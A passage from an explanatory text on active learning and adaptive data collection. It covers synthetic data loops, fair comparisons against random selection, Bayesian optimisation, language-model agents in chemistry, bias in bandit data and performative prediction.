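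The program can also influence which examples exist in the first place. A common way to train a small language model, the *student*, is to have a larger one, the *teacher*, write questions and answers for it. Developers usually generate the whole dataset before training starts. Kessler, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Active Synthetic Data Generation for Finetuning Language Models*, instead let the student's current weaknesses guide the teacher:

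1. The student answers the questions in a seed dataset.
2. A scoring rule selects 1,000 of these questions.
3. The teacher writes a new question modelled on each one, then answers it with its reasoning.
4. The student trains on all the synthetic data so far, starting again from its original weights.
5. The updated student answers the seed questions, and the loop repeats.

The query here is a request for a new example, and the teacher is the oracle. Kessler and colleagues tested the loop on four tasks, each with a different student:

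| Task | Student |
|---|---|
| School maths problems (GSM8K) | Mistral-7B |
| The easier levels of a competition maths dataset | Llama-3-8B |
| Logical deduction (ProntoQA) | Qwen1.5-7B |
| Making 24 from four numbers (Game of 24) | Qwen2.5-7B |

GPT-4o was the teacher for the first three tasks. For Game of 24, o3-mini worked backwards from known solutions. For example, it could take 13 × 8 − 10 × 8 = 24, replace the first two numbers with unknowns, and solve for other values that make 24.

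Choosing seed questions at random is equivalent to generating a fixed dataset, because the student doesn't influence which questions are chosen. Random choice needed 1.3 to 2 times as much data to match the best selection rule, depending on the task.

The most reliable rule, which was also one of the simplest, scores each question by the student's loss on its own answer. This loss is the average of −ln *p* over the answer's tokens (words or parts of words), where *p* is the probability the student gave each token. If every token had a probability of 0.9, the loss is 0.11, and if every token had 0.6, it is 0.51. The program selects the questions with the highest loss, so this is uncertainty sampling applied to whole answers.

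This worked at least as well overall as asking the teacher to judge the student's answers, which takes much more computation because the teacher must write its own answer to each question and then score both. Selecting by scores from a separate reward model was less dependable. On Game of 24 it did worse than random selection, partly because the reward model gave longer answers higher scores. BADGE, which also selects for variety, was not much better than random overall. Kessler and colleagues suggest that the teacher's rewriting already adds noise and that diverse selection may make this worse.

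Selecting examples by the student's loss on its own answer can miss serious mistakes, because a student that is confidently wrong has a low loss on that answer. The loss on the correct answer also detects these mistakes, but Kessler and colleagues found that it worked less well. One possible reason is that this loss can be high only because the student would have worded the answer differently.

The loop can work only if new questions resemble the seeds in difficulty. A seed's difficulty was only weakly related to that of the question generated from it, because the teacher may simplify a hard question or complicate an easy one. The relationship was strong across whole datasets, where harder sets of seeds led to harder sets of synthetic questions.

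The comparison with random seeds doesn't show how much the repeated scoring contributes. A fixed dataset built from the questions the original student found hardest might achieve part of the gain without retraining between rounds.

Researchers have begun to apply the idea elsewhere. *Know What You Don't Know* (2026) describes a similar loop for agents that use tools. In each round, the system generates verified examples of successfully completed tasks, aimed at the kinds of interaction the agent still handles badly. But *Concentration, Not Uncertainty* (2026) reports that targeted synthetic images did not help a model detect camouflaged objects. The system allocated a fixed number of synthetic images to the kinds of real photograph where the model's predictions differed most from those of a running average of its earlier versions. The model and this average can easily make the same mistakes,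 which comparing their predictions doesn't reveal. The image generator also ran only once, before training, so it couldn't adapt as the model's weaknesses changed.

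## How often does chosen data beat random data?

Papers that introduce a new way of choosing training data usually report that it beats random selection. Later comparisons of active learning methods often find only small gains, and some rules do worse than random selection. Bayesian optimisation has a better record against random search, at least for tuning machine-learning models. There is less evidence from automated laboratories, because a live search rarely includes a random comparison.

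### What a fair comparison needs

To test fairly whether margin sampling would save its radiologist any work, the hospital would give margin sampling and random selection the same number of labels, including those that start the loop and any used to adjust the classifier's settings. It would then test both classifiers on the same separate, random sample of scans, because the scans a program picks for labelling aren't typical of the archive.

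Both classifiers also need good settings. Otherwise, researchers can credit a query rule with an improvement that a better learning rate (the size of each training step) would have brought on its own. Lüth, Bungert and colleagues (2023), in *Navigating the Pitfalls of Active Learning Evaluation*, tuned the learning rate and two other settings before the first query. With 200 labels, their image classifier was about as accurate (roughly 44 per cent) as one from an earlier study with 1,000 labels. However, this comparison doesn't count the labels in the validation set they used for tuning, which was five times as large as the starting set. A team with a very small budget couldn't label that many examples.

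A comparison also needs several *seeds*, the numbers that fix the starting examples and other random choices in a run. Bui, Maifeld-Carucci and Liu (2025), in *Calibrated Uncertainty Sampling for Active Learning*, trained classifiers on randomly selected photographs, and the final accuracy had a standard deviation of 2 percentage points between runs. If two rules both varied this much, the difference between their averages would have a standard error of 1.6 points with three runs each, so a one-point gain would be very weak evidence that one rule is better. Ten runs each would reduce the standard error to 0.9 points.

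Lüth and colleagues describe a further difficulty, which they call the *validation paradox*. To find out which of five query rules works best on its own scans, the hospital would have to label the scans each rule picks, which could take five times its budget. It therefore has to choose a rule beforehand, using results from other data. Researchers can imitate this by testing a rule on datasets that were not used to develop it. If they tune the rule on a dataset they already have labels for, they use information a real user would not have.

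### Smaller gains for image classifiers

Tests of this kind reduced many of the gains reported for image classifiers. In 2019 Mittal and colleagues combined active learning with semi-supervised learning, which also trains on the unlabelled images. Semi-supervised learning raised accuracy a lot, but active learning lowered it when they started with few labels. Munjal and colleagues then found that random selection with well-tuned settings could outperform newer query rules that used the settings from their original papers.

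Lüth and colleagues tested four query rules on five image datasets. They did not use two of the datasets, photographs of vehicles and of skin lesions, during development. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two standard collections of small photographs, their random baseline beat the results that several recent papers had reported for their own methods.

Active learning still helped in many of their tests. BADGE, which selects examples that are both uncertain and varied, was never worse than random selection. Gains were generally larger when some classes were rare. If 1 per cent of the scans in a pool show a disease, labelling 500 at random would find only about five cases, and choosing uncertain scans may find more. However, entropy sampling and BALD each fell below random selection in some tests on the vehicle photographs, which results on the development datasets had not indicated would happen.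 Each setting had only three runs, so the small differences between rules are uncertain.

### Margin sampling on tabular data

*Survey of Active Learning Hyperparameters* (Gonsior, Rieß and colleagues, 2025) is the largest comparison so far. It tested 28 implementations of query rules on 92 datasets, with three types of classifier and six batch sizes. Including repeated runs, it covered 4.6 million combinations and took about 3.6 million processor-hours. Only the rules based on the margin between the top two labels beat random selection overall, and on most datasets the rules differed by less than 1 per cent.

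The ranking partly measures software quality. Any run that crashed or took more than five minutes for a round scored zero. Gonsior and colleagues chose five minutes because they thought an annotator would wait about the length of a coffee break. Slow or unreliable programs therefore rank lower than the data they choose would justify. Scores from two implementations of the same rule, QUIRE, had a correlation of only 0.45.

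An accuracy gain of one percentage point can still be worth having. Suppose a classifier's error is 6 per cent with 1,000 randomly chosen labels and halves whenever the number of labels quadruples. Random selection would then need 1,440 labels to reach 5 per cent. A selection rule that reached 5 per cent with 1,000 labels would need almost a third fewer, although its accuracy at 1,000 labels was only one point higher. If the learning curve has nearly levelled off, even a tiny gain in accuracy can correspond to many labels, but the model's users may not need the extra accuracy.

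Gonsior and colleagues also tested how stable their ranking of rules was by drawing random subsets of their combinations. Rankings from fewer than about 2,000 combinations could be very different from the full one, while those from 4,000 were nearly always similar. Several earlier benchmarks had fewer than 1,000 combinations, which helps to explain why their recommended rules differ, and the conflicting studies of preference data covered only a few dozen.

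Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026), in *probly*, compared newer ways of estimating uncertainty. Two of their datasets were tables: 20,000 handwritten capital letters, each described by a row of measurements, and a million artificial examples in five classes. The third was CIFAR-10. They averaged accuracy over all rounds of labelling, with ten runs for each table and five for the photographs:

| Model and query rule | Letters (%) | Artificial data (%) | CIFAR-10 (%) |
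|---|---|---|---|
| Single network, random | 93.4 | 87.5 | 79.4 |
| Single network, margin | 95.9 | 89.0 | 81.5 |
| Dropout, epistemic uncertainty | 96.2 | 65.5 | 81.7 |
| Dropout, total uncertainty | 96.3 | 82.2 | 81.7 |
| Deep ensemble, epistemic uncertainty | 96.0 | 78.3 | 84.3 |
| Deep ensemble, total uncertainty | 95.9 | 85.7 | 84.3 |

A deep ensemble is a committee of separately trained networks. Dropout imitates a committee by switching off random parts of one network. Total uncertainty includes both epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty.

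Hofman and colleagues write that no method beat the single network with margin sampling on the tables, and that most failed to beat random selection. Their results support this for the artificial data, where all 19 of the more elaborate uncertainty methods did worse than the single network with random selection. But on the letters, 13 of 18 methods beat random selection when they queried by total uncertainty, and three slightly beat margin sampling. Margin sampling with *label smoothing*, which trains the network to be less confident, did best on both tables.

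Some of the failures probably come from the models rather than from the data they chose. One Bayesian neural network averaged only 43.5 per cent on the artificial data, which suggests that it learns badly from a few hundred labels. The two dropout rows are a cleaner comparison because they use the same type of model. In those rows, querying by epistemic uncertainty did 17 points worse than querying by total uncertainty.

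The example of the two coins would lead us to expect the opposite, since only epistemic uncertainty shrinks with more data. Hofman and colleagues suggest that this result occurred because aleatoric uncertainty is high near the boundaries between classes, where labels are useful. Another possible reason is the size of the pool. On the artificial data, the program picked 100 examples at a time from almost 800,000, or one in 8,000, while on the letters it started by picking one in 15. In a huge pool, the most extreme scores may mostly come from errors in the uncertainty estimate. BALD also performed worse with a larger pool in the experiment by Bickford Smith and colleagues.

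On CIFAR-10, the deep ensemble trained on chosen data beat the single network trained on random data by 4.9 points. But an ensemble trained on random data matched the single network that used margin sampling, so roughly 2 of those points came from the ensemble being a better classifier.

Bui and colleagues found more consistent gains on images. All rules shared the same training settings, and these are the final accuracies over ten runs:

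| Dataset | Random (%) | Least confidence (%) | BADGE (%) | Bui and colleagues' rule (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 93.2 | 95.5 | 95.7 | 95.9 |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 87.6 | 89.5 | 89.6 | 90.1 |
| Clothing (Fashion-MNIST) | 77.9 | 79.6 | 80.3 | 81.9 |
| Photographs (CIFAR-10) | 63.8 | 66.1 | 67.0 | 67.0 |

Margin sampling, BALD and core-set selection also finished above random selection on all four datasets. Active learning can therefore work, but it is harder to predict when it will.

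### Why chosen data can be worse than random data

A program makes its first choices using a classifier trained on very few examples. With five labels per class, the classifier's uncertainty may depend more on which examples happened to come first than on which ones are hard. Researchers call this the *cold start problem*. Starting with more random labels would help, but they use up the labeling budget. Lüth and colleagues saw fewer such failures than earlier studies did, which they attribute to careful tuning and to batches that suited the size of the task.

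On CIFAR-100, BALD did badly with a classifier that had 2,000 labels and got about half of the images right, but it helped classifiers with similar accuracy that had 5,000 labels. Classifier accuracy alone therefore doesn't explain BALD's poor result, and Lüth and colleagues leave the difference unexplained.

Other examples stay uncertain because the model can't learn them. Karamcheti and colleagues studied this in *Mind Your Outliers!* (2021), using systems that answer questions about pictures. A wide range of query rules failed to beat random selection because they kept choosing groups of questions that the models never learned to answer. Some required reading text in the picture, and others required knowledge the picture didn't contain. Active learning used labels more efficiently when the pool held fewer such questions. The hospital could likewise remove unreadable scans beforehand, but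 readable scans that the classifier will never learn from are much harder to recognise.

#### Confident mistakes on unfamiliar data

Uncertainty estimates can also fail in the cases where the program relies on them. Dale, Li and colleagues (2025), in *When Active Learning Fails*, trained models to predict the formation energy of materials, a measure of their stability. They left every compound containing fluorine out of the training data. The model's average error was 0.036 electronvolts per atom on familiar kinds of compounds and 1.09 on fluorine compounds, about thirty times as large. When they left out iron compounds instead, the error on iron compounds was 0.064.

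The program then added fluorine compounds to the training data, choosing those on which an ensemble's predictions varied most. This did no better than random selection until the program had added about 20 per cent of the available compounds, or about 50 per cent when the ensemble was built another way. Two simpler types of model, both made of decision trees, also did no better than random selection at first. For iron, the ordinary ensemble did slightly better than random selection, but the difference was smaller than the variation between the five runs.

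None of the models in the ensemble had trained on fluorine compounds, so they may all have made the same confident mistakes. Random selection was also harder to beat because the pool contained only fluorine compounds, so any choice added data on the unfamiliar chemistry. Uncertainty might still have helped distinguish fluorine compounds from familiar ones, but the experiment didn't test this.

*Calibration* adjusts a model's stated uncertainty to match its actual errors. For example, if a calibrated classifier gives each of 100 scans an 80 per cent chance of showing a tumour, about 80 of them will show one. Dale and colleagues tried two kinds of calibration, neither of which reliably helped. The first multiplies all the standard deviations by the same factor, which cannot change their order, so the program picks the same compounds as before. The second fits a neural network that can change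 the order, but it learns the correction from familiar compounds.

Bui and colleagues use calibration differently, by querying the unlabelled examples with the largest estimated calibration errors and using the classifier's uncertainty to break ties. To estimate the error for an example, their program finds labelled examples with similar predictions and checks how often those predictions were right. If the classifier gives a scan a 90 per cent chance of showing a tumour, but only 70 per cent of labelled scans with similar predictions show one, the estimated error is 20 percentage points.

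They also deliberately miscalibrated a classifier by rescaling its outputs by a different random amount for each image. Least-confidence sampling then chose less useful images, and accuracy fell. This is good evidence that miscalibration can cause active learning to fail, because nothing else about the data had changed.

The two studies are compatible. In Bui and colleagues' experiments, the pool and the test images came from the same source, so errors on labelled images were a reasonable guide to errors on the rest. In the other study, errors on compounds without fluorine poorly predicted errors on compounds with it. The hospital should expect the same problem if it buys a new kind of scanner.

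#### Batches and pretrained features

Chosen data can also fail to beat random data because a program that scores examples one by one can fill a batch with near-copies. Lüth and colleagues varied the batch size on CIFAR-100 between 50 and 2,000. With the smallest batches, BALD improved from worse than random selection to about as good. Batch size had little effect on the other rules, and BADGE worked well at every size. Smaller batches require more retraining, so BADGE is the more practical remedy when training takes hours.

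Finally, good features can make random data sufficient. In *self-supervised* pretraining, a network first learns from unlabelled images to give similar images similar features. Lüth and colleagues found that this pretraining generally improved accuracy but reduced active learning's advantage over random selection.

Suppose pretraining sorts the images into ten tight clusters of equal size, one for each class. The classifier then needs little more than one label from each cluster. Fifty random labels would miss a given class only 0.5 per cent of the time, so active learning could improve very little on random selection. But if one class made up only 1 per cent of the pool, fifty random labels would miss it 61 per cent of the time. Active learning should therefore remain useful for rare classes even when the features are excellent.

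### Bayesian optimisation against random search

Random search tries candidates at random and keeps the best. It needs 59 trials for a 95 per cent chance of finding a candidate in the top 5 per cent, and about 300 for the top 1 per cent, however many inputs there are. These results are good enough for many purposes, and random search requires no surrogate model.

The best-studied use is *hyperparameter tuning*, the search for good values of settings, such as the learning rate, that must be fixed before training. In 2012 Bergstra and Bengio explained that random search beats a regular grid here because usually only a few of the settings matter much. A grid of three learning rates and three values of another setting takes nine trials, whereas nine random trials would test nine different learning rates.

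Bayesian optimisation generally does better than random search, but estimates of its advantage vary widely. Li and colleagues compared tuning methods on 117 datasets in the paper that introduced Hyperband, a method that stops unpromising training runs early. The Bayesian methods beat random search, but random search with twice as many trials was competitive with them. *Bayesian Optimization is Superior to Random Search for Machine Learning Hyperparameter Tuning*, a 2021 paper by Turner and colleagues, analysed a tuning competition and found that the best entries were more than 100 times as efficient as random search.

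These results differ less than they appear to, because random search improves slowly once it has found a good setting. After 100 trials, its best setting is on average in the top 1 per cent of all settings, and after 10,000 it is in the top 0.01 per cent. If many settings are nearly as good as the best one, the extra trials may add only a fraction of a percentage point of accuracy, and a hundredfold saving would matter only to someone who wants that fraction. The competition entries were also newer and probably better than the methods in the earlier comparison.

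### Replayed chemistry experiments

Researchers often test these methods for automated laboratories by replaying old data. They take a set of completed experiments, hide the results, and reveal each one only when the program selects that experiment. They know which experiment was best, and they can repeat the search as often as they like.

Liu, Isbrandt and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap*, replayed a search for the best way to make a dye. A plate held 28 wells, with six oxidants at four concentrations each and four controls. A language-model agent, Claude Opus 5, chose which wells to measure. There were three runs for each budget shown here:

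| Measurements allowed | Runs in which the agent found the best well | Chance of success with random choice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 3 | 4% |
| 2 | 0 of 3 | 7% |
| 4 | 2 of 3 | 14% |
| 8 | 3 of 3 | 29% |
| 12 | 3 of 3 | 43% |

The agent typically found the best well on about its seventh measurement, compared with an average of 14.5 for a random order. It did so in all three runs limited to eight measurements. Random choice would succeed in all three only about 2 per cent of the time, so luck is an unlikely explanation. The agent's behaviour also depended on its budget. In the single run that allowed all 28 measurements, it worked through the plate in order and reached the best well on its 21st measurement.

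Random order is a weak baseline on this plate, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge. The best well contained potassium permanganate at the highest of the four concentrations. Measuring each of the six oxidants once at its highest concentration would have found this well within six measurements, and after 3.5 on average. Choosing the highest concentration first takes some hindsight, but a chemist might well have started there. The replay shows that the agent could use the structure of the plate, but not that it did so better than a simple schedule or a Bayesian optimiser, since Liu and colleagues tested neither.

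The saving was also modest. All 28 reactions had already taken place, so good choices saved only instrument time, at 15 minutes per well. Stopping after seven measurements instead of 14.5 would save nearly two hours, though the agent's reasoning took 10 to 24 minutes in most of its longer campaigns. The saving would be much larger if the agent chose which reactions to run.

### Language-model agents and Bayesian optimisers

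A language-model agent has no fixed formula for choosing experiments, unlike a Bayesian optimiser, but it can draw on chemical knowledge. In tests by Akke and colleagues, such agents still didn't beat the best statistical method on average.

They removed the names and descriptions from some prompts, leaving only coded options, to test how much chemical knowledge helped. The knowledge was worth about one batch of experiments on average, but the 95 per cent interval ran from −0.2 to 2.6 batches, so it may not have helped at all. Sometimes it led to worse choices. In one reaction, GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.5 consistently avoided the ligand (a molecule that binds to the metal catalyst) that gave the best results. GPT-5.4 also chose too many amino acids of one type when the prompt named a particular protein, although that type did worse on average.

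Agents can also fail to make a valid choice. In *ActMOF* (2026), language models chose conditions for making porous crystals, and a fallback rule picked conditions at random when they failed. GPT-4o needed the fallback in 54 of 195 rounds and GPT-5-mini in 70. One model once justified a proposal by stating that nobody had yet tried that exact condition, although it had requested it in an earlier round. Both are older models, but researchers should still report how many queries an agent chose itself, because mixing in random queries could make the agent look better or worse than it is.

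### Live campaigns rarely have a control

Replays can understate a good optimiser's advantage over random selection. A program can pick only experiments that somebody has already run, and chemists tend to run the ones they expect to work. Random selection from such a list may therefore do much better than random selection from everything a laboratory could try. With only 28 candidates, random selection will also find the best one fairly soon, whereas in a continuous range of mixtures it might never come close.

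In a live campaign, the program sends its choices to real equipment and must handle failed samples and busy instruments. Before the replay, the agent in the study by Liu and colleagues ran the physical instrument for more than eight hours without a message from a researcher, and flagged two wells as probable failed transfers. But the operator had asked it to measure every well, so this part of the study tested how well it could run the instrument and interpret the results, not how well it could choose which wells to measure.

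The more common problem is that a live campaign has nothing to compare its choices with. A laboratory's best catalyst so far can improve from batch to batch even under random search, and it can never get worse. If the quality of random candidates followed a normal distribution, the best of 10 would on average be 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, the best of 100 would be 2.5 and the best of 1,000 would be 3.2. The robot scientist's yeast experiments are more informative than most because they included random choices as a control.

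Few laboratories want to spend half their budget on random experiments, but they could reserve one run in ten. After 300 experiments they would have 30 random results, enough for a rough estimate of how good a typical candidate is and how much candidates vary. They could then estimate how far random search would have got with the full budget, although 30 results are too few to estimate much about very rare, exceptional candidates. The random runs would also give the surrogate model data from regions it had rarely sampled.

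## What goes wrong when a model learns from data it chose?

A query rule picks scans because they are unusual in some way, so the labelled scans soon stop resembling the archive. A classifier trained on them may do badly on ordinary patients, who will make up most of its cases, and labelling more scans chosen the same way doesn't always fix this.

Dasgupta, in *Two faces of active learning*, constructs a case where it never does. In terms of the protein test, patients fall into four groups, in order of rising concentration:

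- The lowest 45 per cent are healthy.
- The next 5 per cent are ill.
- The next 5 per cent, midway between the two large groups, are half healthy (the lower half) and half ill.
- The highest 45 per cent are ill.

The classifier can use only one threshold. The best one lies between the first two groups and misdiagnoses the healthy half of the third group, which is 2.5 per cent of all patients.

About 35 per cent of the time, ten patients labelled at random all come from the two large groups. When this happens, the first threshold falls roughly midway between those groups, inside the third group, and the program queries the patients closest to it. Every later query also falls in the third group, and the threshold settles in the middle of it. That threshold misdiagnoses the whole second group, 5 per cent of patients, however many labels the program requests. The program never queries the second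 group because it classifies those patients as healthy with high confidence.

Dasgupta's remedy is a version of the stream learner that queries an example only if the remaining classifiers disagree about it. Since no threshold fits every patient, the program keeps every threshold whose error so far is close to the lowest. When only the two large groups have labels, this includes every threshold between them, so the program queries the second group as well. It also adds inferred labels for the patients it doesn't query, which keeps the training data in the same proportions as the population.

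### Weighting the labels

A more general correction is *importance weighting*, which weights each labelled example in inverse proportion to the probability that the program would choose it. Suppose that 10 per cent of the hospital's scans are hard, and the classifier gets 30 per cent of those wrong but only 2 per cent of the easy ones. Its error rate on the whole archive is 4.8 per cent. If half of the 500 labelled scans are hard, its error rate on the labelled set is 16 per cent. Hard scans are five times as common in the labelled set as in the archive, so each gets a weight of 0.2, while each easy scan gets a weight of 1.8. With these weights, the error rate on the labelled set is on average 4.8 per cent, the same as on the archive.

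Beygelzimer and colleagues used such weights for streams. With a pool, the probabilities change as the program removes examples, and simple weights give the wrong answer. Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth (2021), in *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning*, derived weights that work for pools. If the program labels *M* of *N* examples and had probability *q*ₘ of making its *m*th choice, that label's weight is

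*v*ₘ = 1 + (*N* − *M*)/(*N* − *m*) × (1/((*N* − *m* + 1)*q*ₘ) − 1)

Under random selection, *q*ₘ is 1/(*N* − *m* + 1) and every weight is 1. The weights are also all 1 if the program labels the whole pool.

The correction can greatly increase variance, though it doesn't in the hospital example, where the weighted estimate has a standard error of 0.85 percentage points, slightly below the 0.96 for 500 random labels. But if 99 per cent of the chosen scans were hard, about five easy scans would represent 45,000. A mistake on one of them would add 18 points to the estimated error rate, and the standard error would be 5.7 points, more than the error rate itself. Farquhar and colleagues prove that the weighted estimate would be exact if each scan were sampled with probability proportional to its loss, but the program would need to know the losses in advance.

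Weighting can't correct for scans the program had no chance of picking, and a rule that always picks the highest-scoring scan gives every other scan a probability of zero. The program can avoid this by picking at random a small share of the time, or by turning its scores into probabilities and using those to pick.

### When the bias helps

Farquhar and colleagues found that better weights produced better models for linear regression, where a straight line has to compromise between unusual points and typical ones. For a Bayesian neural network with about 80,000 parameters, the weights removed the bias from the estimated loss, but training with them made the network slightly worse at recognising handwritten digits.

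The paper's explanation is that two errors partly cancel. A flexible network fits its training examples too closely, so its training loss is lower than its loss on new data. Chosen examples are harder than average, which raises the training loss. Weighting removes only the second error. The measurements fit this explanation, since overfitting was minor for linear regression, but for the digits it was about as large as the selection bias and had the opposite sign. The experiments covered only small networks and simple images, so they don't establish that large models benefit from leaving the selection bias uncorrected.

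Testing is different, because there is no overfitting to cancel if the test scans were not used in training. The hospital should therefore weight its labels when it estimates the error rate, even if it trains without weights. Farquhar and colleagues checked 15 highly cited papers on active learning for images with neural networks. Two mentioned the bias, and none corrected it.

In 1992, David MacKay gave a Bayesian argument for ignoring the bias. The posterior depends on the inputs and labels the program has seen, not on why it asked for them. But this assumes that one of the models under consideration is right. In Dasgupta's example, no single threshold is right, so the best compromise depends on how many patients each group contains.

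### Good luck fades and bad luck stays

Choosing data also biases simple averages. Toss two fair coins once each, then toss the one that did better again, breaking ties at random. These are the four equally likely results of the first two tosses:

| Coin A | Coin B | Third toss | Expected final average of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | Heads | Either coin | 0.875 |
| Heads | Tails | A | 0.75 |
| Tails | Heads | B | 0 |
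| Tails | Tails | Either coin | 0.125 |

The mean of the last column is 0.4375, not 0.5, and the same is true for coin B. If A starts with heads, it will probably get another toss, which pulls its average back towards 0.5. If it starts with tails, it will probably get no second toss, so its average stays at zero.

Nie, Tian and colleagues (2017), in *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias*, proved that averages are too low whenever an algorithm tends to favour options that have done well, under mild conditions that cover the greedy rule, epsilon-greedy and Thompson sampling. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2019), in *Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?*, give the size of the bias for an arm as

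bias = −Cov(average, number of pulls) / E[number of pulls]

For the coins this is −0.094/1.5, or −0.0625. The total number of heads isn't biased in this way. Each coin gets 1.5 tosses and 0.75 heads on average, so dividing all the heads by all the tosses over many repeats of the experiment would give 0.5.

Reported results can still be too high. Someone who reports only the coin with the higher final average will report 0.69 on average. Stopping at a good moment has a similar effect. A player who tosses one fair coin until the first head and then reports the share of heads will also report 0.69 on average. Shin and colleagues show that these upward biases can outweigh the downward one. A company that uses a bandit algorithm to find its best advertisement may therefore overestimate how well that advertisement will do and underestimate the others.

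The downward bias can be small for a well-designed algorithm, though it shrinks slowly. Wang, Chen and Lu (2026), in *Sharp Characterization of Bias in Post-Bandit Inference*, worked out its size for UCB1 over long horizons. For two fair coins, their formula puts the observed average about 0.06 standard errors too low after 10,000 rounds and 0.05 after a million. A one-sided test designed for a 5 per cent false-alarm rate would have a rate of about 5.6 per cent. In a two-sided test, the bias's main effects on the two tails cancel. Algorithms that explore more have less bias but more regret.

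### Correcting bandit data

The inverse-probability weighting that Exp3 applies to losses also removes this bias, if the analyst records a zero for each round when the player pulled another arm and averages over all rounds.

*Confidence Intervals for Policy Evaluation in Adaptive Experiments* (Hadad, Hirshberg and colleagues, 2019) shows why this isn't enough for a confidence interval. In its example, two equally good arms each get half of the pulls in the first half of an experiment. The arm with the higher average then gets 90 per cent of the rest. An arm's later rewards get a weight of 1.1 if it was lucky early on and 10 if it was unlucky, so the estimate is about twice as spread out in the unlucky runs as in the lucky ones. Together, the two kinds of run give a distribution with heavier tails than a normal one, which makes the usual interval of two standard errors unreliable.

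In Hadad and colleagues' solution, the analyst first predicts each reward from earlier data and applies the inverse-probability weight only to the difference between the reward and the prediction. The analyst then gives less weight to rounds in which the arm was unlikely to be pulled, so that no run depends on a few very large terms. This introduces a small bias, but as the experiment grows, the bias disappears and normal confidence intervals become valid again. Hadad and colleagues point out that no method can make these intervals valid for an arm that the algorithm stops pulling after a limited number of rounds.

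Inverse-probability weights also can't be used with UCB1, because it never chooses at random. Wang, Chen and Lu suggest subtracting the bias that their formula predicts. *Bandit Simulation for Average Reward Inference* (2026) instead fits a simulator to the data and uses it to build confidence intervals for a policy's average reward that allow for the simulator's errors. Bibaut and Kallus describe "always-valid" intervals as another option in *Demistifying Inference after Adaptive Experiments* (2024), but warn that the inequalities behind most bandit algorithms can make intervals much wider than necessary.

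Medical researchers often don't check for these problems. Song, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical inference under response-adaptive experimental designs*, reviewed 36 health and biostatistics studies. Where each measure was relevant, 26 of 32 studies calculated the chance of detecting a real effect, but only 8 of 35 measured the bias of the estimate, and 5 of 12 checked whether confidence intervals contained the true value as often as they should. A trial can be good at identifying the better treatment and still give a poor estimate of how much better it is. The simplest safeguard is to assign a fixed number of patients at random and estimate the effect from them alone, although using fewer patients makes the confidence interval wider.

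### Lenders and shopping assistants

A lender sees repayments only from people it lends to. If it wrongly approves a group of applicants, their defaults will reveal the mistake, but if it wrongly rejects a group, it gets no data about them, and retraining on its own loans won't correct the mistake. This problem is called *one-sided feedback*, and the greedy bandit player gets stuck for the same reason.

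Jiang and colleagues describe a similar trap for a shopping assistant. The assistant finds good deals at one online shop, so it visits that shop more often and collects more of its pages. Its developers use those pages to improve the simulated web it trains on. The assistant gets better at using that shop, earns higher rewards there, and eventually stops visiting shops that may be cheaper.

A model can also change the outcomes themselves. Suppose a lender charges more to borrowers it considers risky, and the higher payments cause more defaults. In one group, the default rate is 10 per cent plus half of the rate the lender predicted. If the lender predicts 60 per cent, 40 per cent of borrowers default. After retraining, it predicts 40 per cent, and 30 per cent default. With further retraining, the predictions converge to 20 per cent, where the prediction and the outcome agree.

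*Performative prediction*, a framework that Perdomo and colleagues introduced in 2020, describes such loops. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, write D(θ) for the distribution of data that results from using a model with parameters θ. A model is *performatively stable* if retraining on the data it produces gives the same model back:

θ_S = argmin over θ of Risk(θ, D(θ_S))

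It is *performatively optimal* if no other model would have a lower loss on the data that the other model itself would produce:

θ_O = argmin over θ of Risk(θ, D(θ))

These can be very different. At the stable prediction of 20 per cent, the lender's average squared error is 0.16. If it predicted that nobody would default, only 10 per cent would, and the error would be 0.10. The lender can't discover this from its existing data, in which 20 per cent is the best prediction. For this reason, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers. They also distinguish learning, which improves predictions about the current data, from *steering*, which changes the data to make them easier to predict. Steering helps borrowers here, but a lender could also make outcomes predictable by setting payments so high that nearly everyone defaults.

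Repeated retraining is sure to converge to a single stable point if

ε < γ/β

where ε measures how much the data change when the model changes, γ how sharply the loss curves around its minimum, and β how strongly the loss's gradient responds to changes in the data. In the lending example, this means that each percentage point of predicted risk must cause less than one point of extra default. If it caused 1.2 points, a prediction of 20 per cent would lead to 34, then 51, then 71.

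Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, shows that a penalty on large predictions can stop such a spiral. If *s* is the part of the outcome that doesn't depend on the model and *b* is the strength of the feedback, each round of retraining gives

next prediction = (*s* + *b* × current prediction) / (1 + δ)

where δ is the size of the penalty. This converges if the absolute value of *b* is less than 1 + δ. With *s* = 10 per cent, *b* = 1.2 and δ = 1, the prediction settles at 12.5 per cent, but 25 per cent of borrowers default. The penalty therefore preserves the order of borrowers whose underlying risks differ, provided the feedback is equally strong for all of them, but the predicted rates are wrong and need a further correction. Hardt's proof also assumes that no kind of applicant disappears from the data entirely. A lender that rejects a whole group violates that assumption,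 so the result offers no protection against one-sided feedback.

### When exploration is worth its cost

Exploration breaks the loop if the program sometimes tries options it would otherwise reject, observes the results, and can learn from them. The shopping assistant can do this with little effort because it can look up prices at other shops without buying anything.

A lender's experiments are expensive. Suppose a repaid loan earns £1,000 and a default loses £8,000, so lending is profitable if more than about 89 per cent of borrowers repay. The lender believes that only 70 per cent of a rejected group would repay, but the true figure is 92. Fifty trial loans would almost certainly show that 70 is wrong, although it would take about 300 to tell 92 from 89 reliably. From the lender's point of view, the fifty loans would lose £85,000 on average if the rate is 70 per cent, and each loan would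 earn an average of £280 if it is 92. With 1,000 more applicants to come, the trial is worthwhile if the lender sees at least a 22 per cent chance that the rate is 92. With only 100 to come, the lender would need to see at least a 67 per cent chance.

This calculation counts only the lender's money. A borrower who defaults may lose a home or be unable to borrow again, while later applicants get most of the benefit from what the lender learned. The same objection applies to giving a patient a treatment that already looks worse. Exploration is easier to justify when the evidence is uncertain, the possible harm is small, and the people have agreed to take part. The lender could begin with small loans or with applicants just below its cut-off, or buy repayment records from lenders that accepted similar people. The lender would learn less from these options about the applicants it considers riskiest,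 and for some of those applicants the fair decision may be not to experiment.

### Training on a model's own outputs

The feedback loop is especially direct when a language model trains on text it has written. Hardt cites work by Shumailov and colleagues, among others, showing that repeated training on generated text can make a model lose parts of the original distribution, a problem known as *model collapse*.

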